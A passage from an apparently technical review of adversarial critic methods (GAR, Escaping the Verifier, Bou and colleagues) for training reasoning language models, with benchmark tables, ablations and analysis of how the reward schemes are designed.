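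The results in the table also leave out failures late in training, because the team checked each run every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Choosing a checkpoint this way again requires known answers.

### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: judging slices

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer check in the policy's reward and adds a critic that judges parts of the solution. The method, GAR, cuts the reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens. The critic briefly analyses each slice and judges it sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 if the final answer is right. The team acknowledges that averaging the slice judgments into a single reward for the whole solution can blur the credit for individual slices.

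The critic earns one reward for telling slices of reference reasoning from the policy's own, and another, with half the weight, for slice verdicts that match whether the final answer is correct. The two conflict when the policy reasons well, because the first rewards the critic for rejecting the policy's sound slices and the second rewards it for accepting them. The second also treats every slice of a solution with a correct answer as sound, even if the slice contains an error.

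Before joint training, the critic learned from slice judgments by OpenAI's o4-mini, with equal numbers of yes and no. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the critic a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. Unlike R-AIRL, GAR has a fixed-critic ablation:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer check only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
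| With GAR's critic, fixed | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Updated to agree with final answers | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Updated to recognise reference reasoning | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Updated with both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Updating the critic instead of keeping it fixed added 2.7 and 2.3 points on the two 30-problem tests, which is less than one extra problem on each. These gains are slightly larger than those from preparing the critic for the task instead of using an ordinary one. The paper averages its main results over three training runs with ten samples each, which makes such a small difference more credible. But Liu and colleagues don't report the critic's accuracy during training, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

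Another experiment shows how well this kind of critic can train a policy to imitate a style. The team trained a critic to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's, then used it to train a policy that never saw Gemini's text. Before training, ten human judges could tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time. After training, they could do so 55.9% of the time, close to guessing. The paper doesn't report whether the policy's math improved in that run.

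GAR also trained a policy without the answer reward, stopping each solution after three slices. This policy reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours for a policy trained on the answer reward alone. This suggests that the critic's judgments are useful on their own, though a short run is a weak test of whether the policy would eventually exploit them.

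Other methods also pair an adversarial critic with an answer check. *AIRL-S* (2025) mixes an adversarially trained PRM with the outcome reward, and an equal mixture worked better than either alone. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the critic rewards closeness to human demonstrations and a separate check tests correctness, so learning the experts' style is part of the goal.

### Escaping the Verifier: comparing final answers

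*Escaping the Verifier*, like DeepSeekMath-V2 for proofs, removes the answer check from the reward. Its critic has to distinguish the policy's answer from an expert's without seeing the policy's reasoning, so it judges whole answers rather than steps.

An earlier version judged one answer at a time, and its rewards became erratic. The comparative version allows ties to address the loss of signal as the policy nears the experts' level. On math problems, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's, so it does best to call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are equivalent, the policy can receive a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random.

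Allowing ties makes the reward more stable but doesn't remove the ceiling on the policy's performance. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer rather than the better one, so if the policy's answers were consistently better, the critic could use their quality to tell them apart from the expert's.

One language model serves as both policy and critic, and half of the critic's examples come from a store of past answers. The team tested the method on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general math problems.

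| Task and model size | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Comparative critic | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The comparative critic came close to the outcome check on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, it trailed by 7 to 10 points. The trained critic also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4% when it reranked 16 answers in a knockout tournament.

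Removing any one component lowered the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without comparisons and 35.4% without the store of past answers. None of these runs kept the critic fixed, so the effect of continuing to train it is unknown.

Training was less stable for writing poems, with the policy's and critic's rewards swinging up and down. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poems to the experts' in 25% of comparisons, so the policy was still well below the level where imitating experts would limit it.

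Bou and colleagues came closer to matching the outcome check by using a separate critic that judges one answer at a time and can be much larger than the policy. The policy's only reward is the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the reference set. To keep the critic from getting too far ahead of the policy, they skip its updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, up to a set number in a row. For their hardest writing task, they also replay old answers and blend each new version of the critic with the previous one.

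On four-digit multiplication, training with critics of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched training on the outcome check. On a programming puzzle based on Countdown, training with a 32-billion-parameter critic overtook outcome-check training after 4,000 steps. Bou and colleagues' method matched the baselines' accuracy but not their efficiency, because it was trained for longer. Numbers and short expressions also leave little room for layout to vary, and when all the reference answers are correct, a policy that matches them solves every problem.
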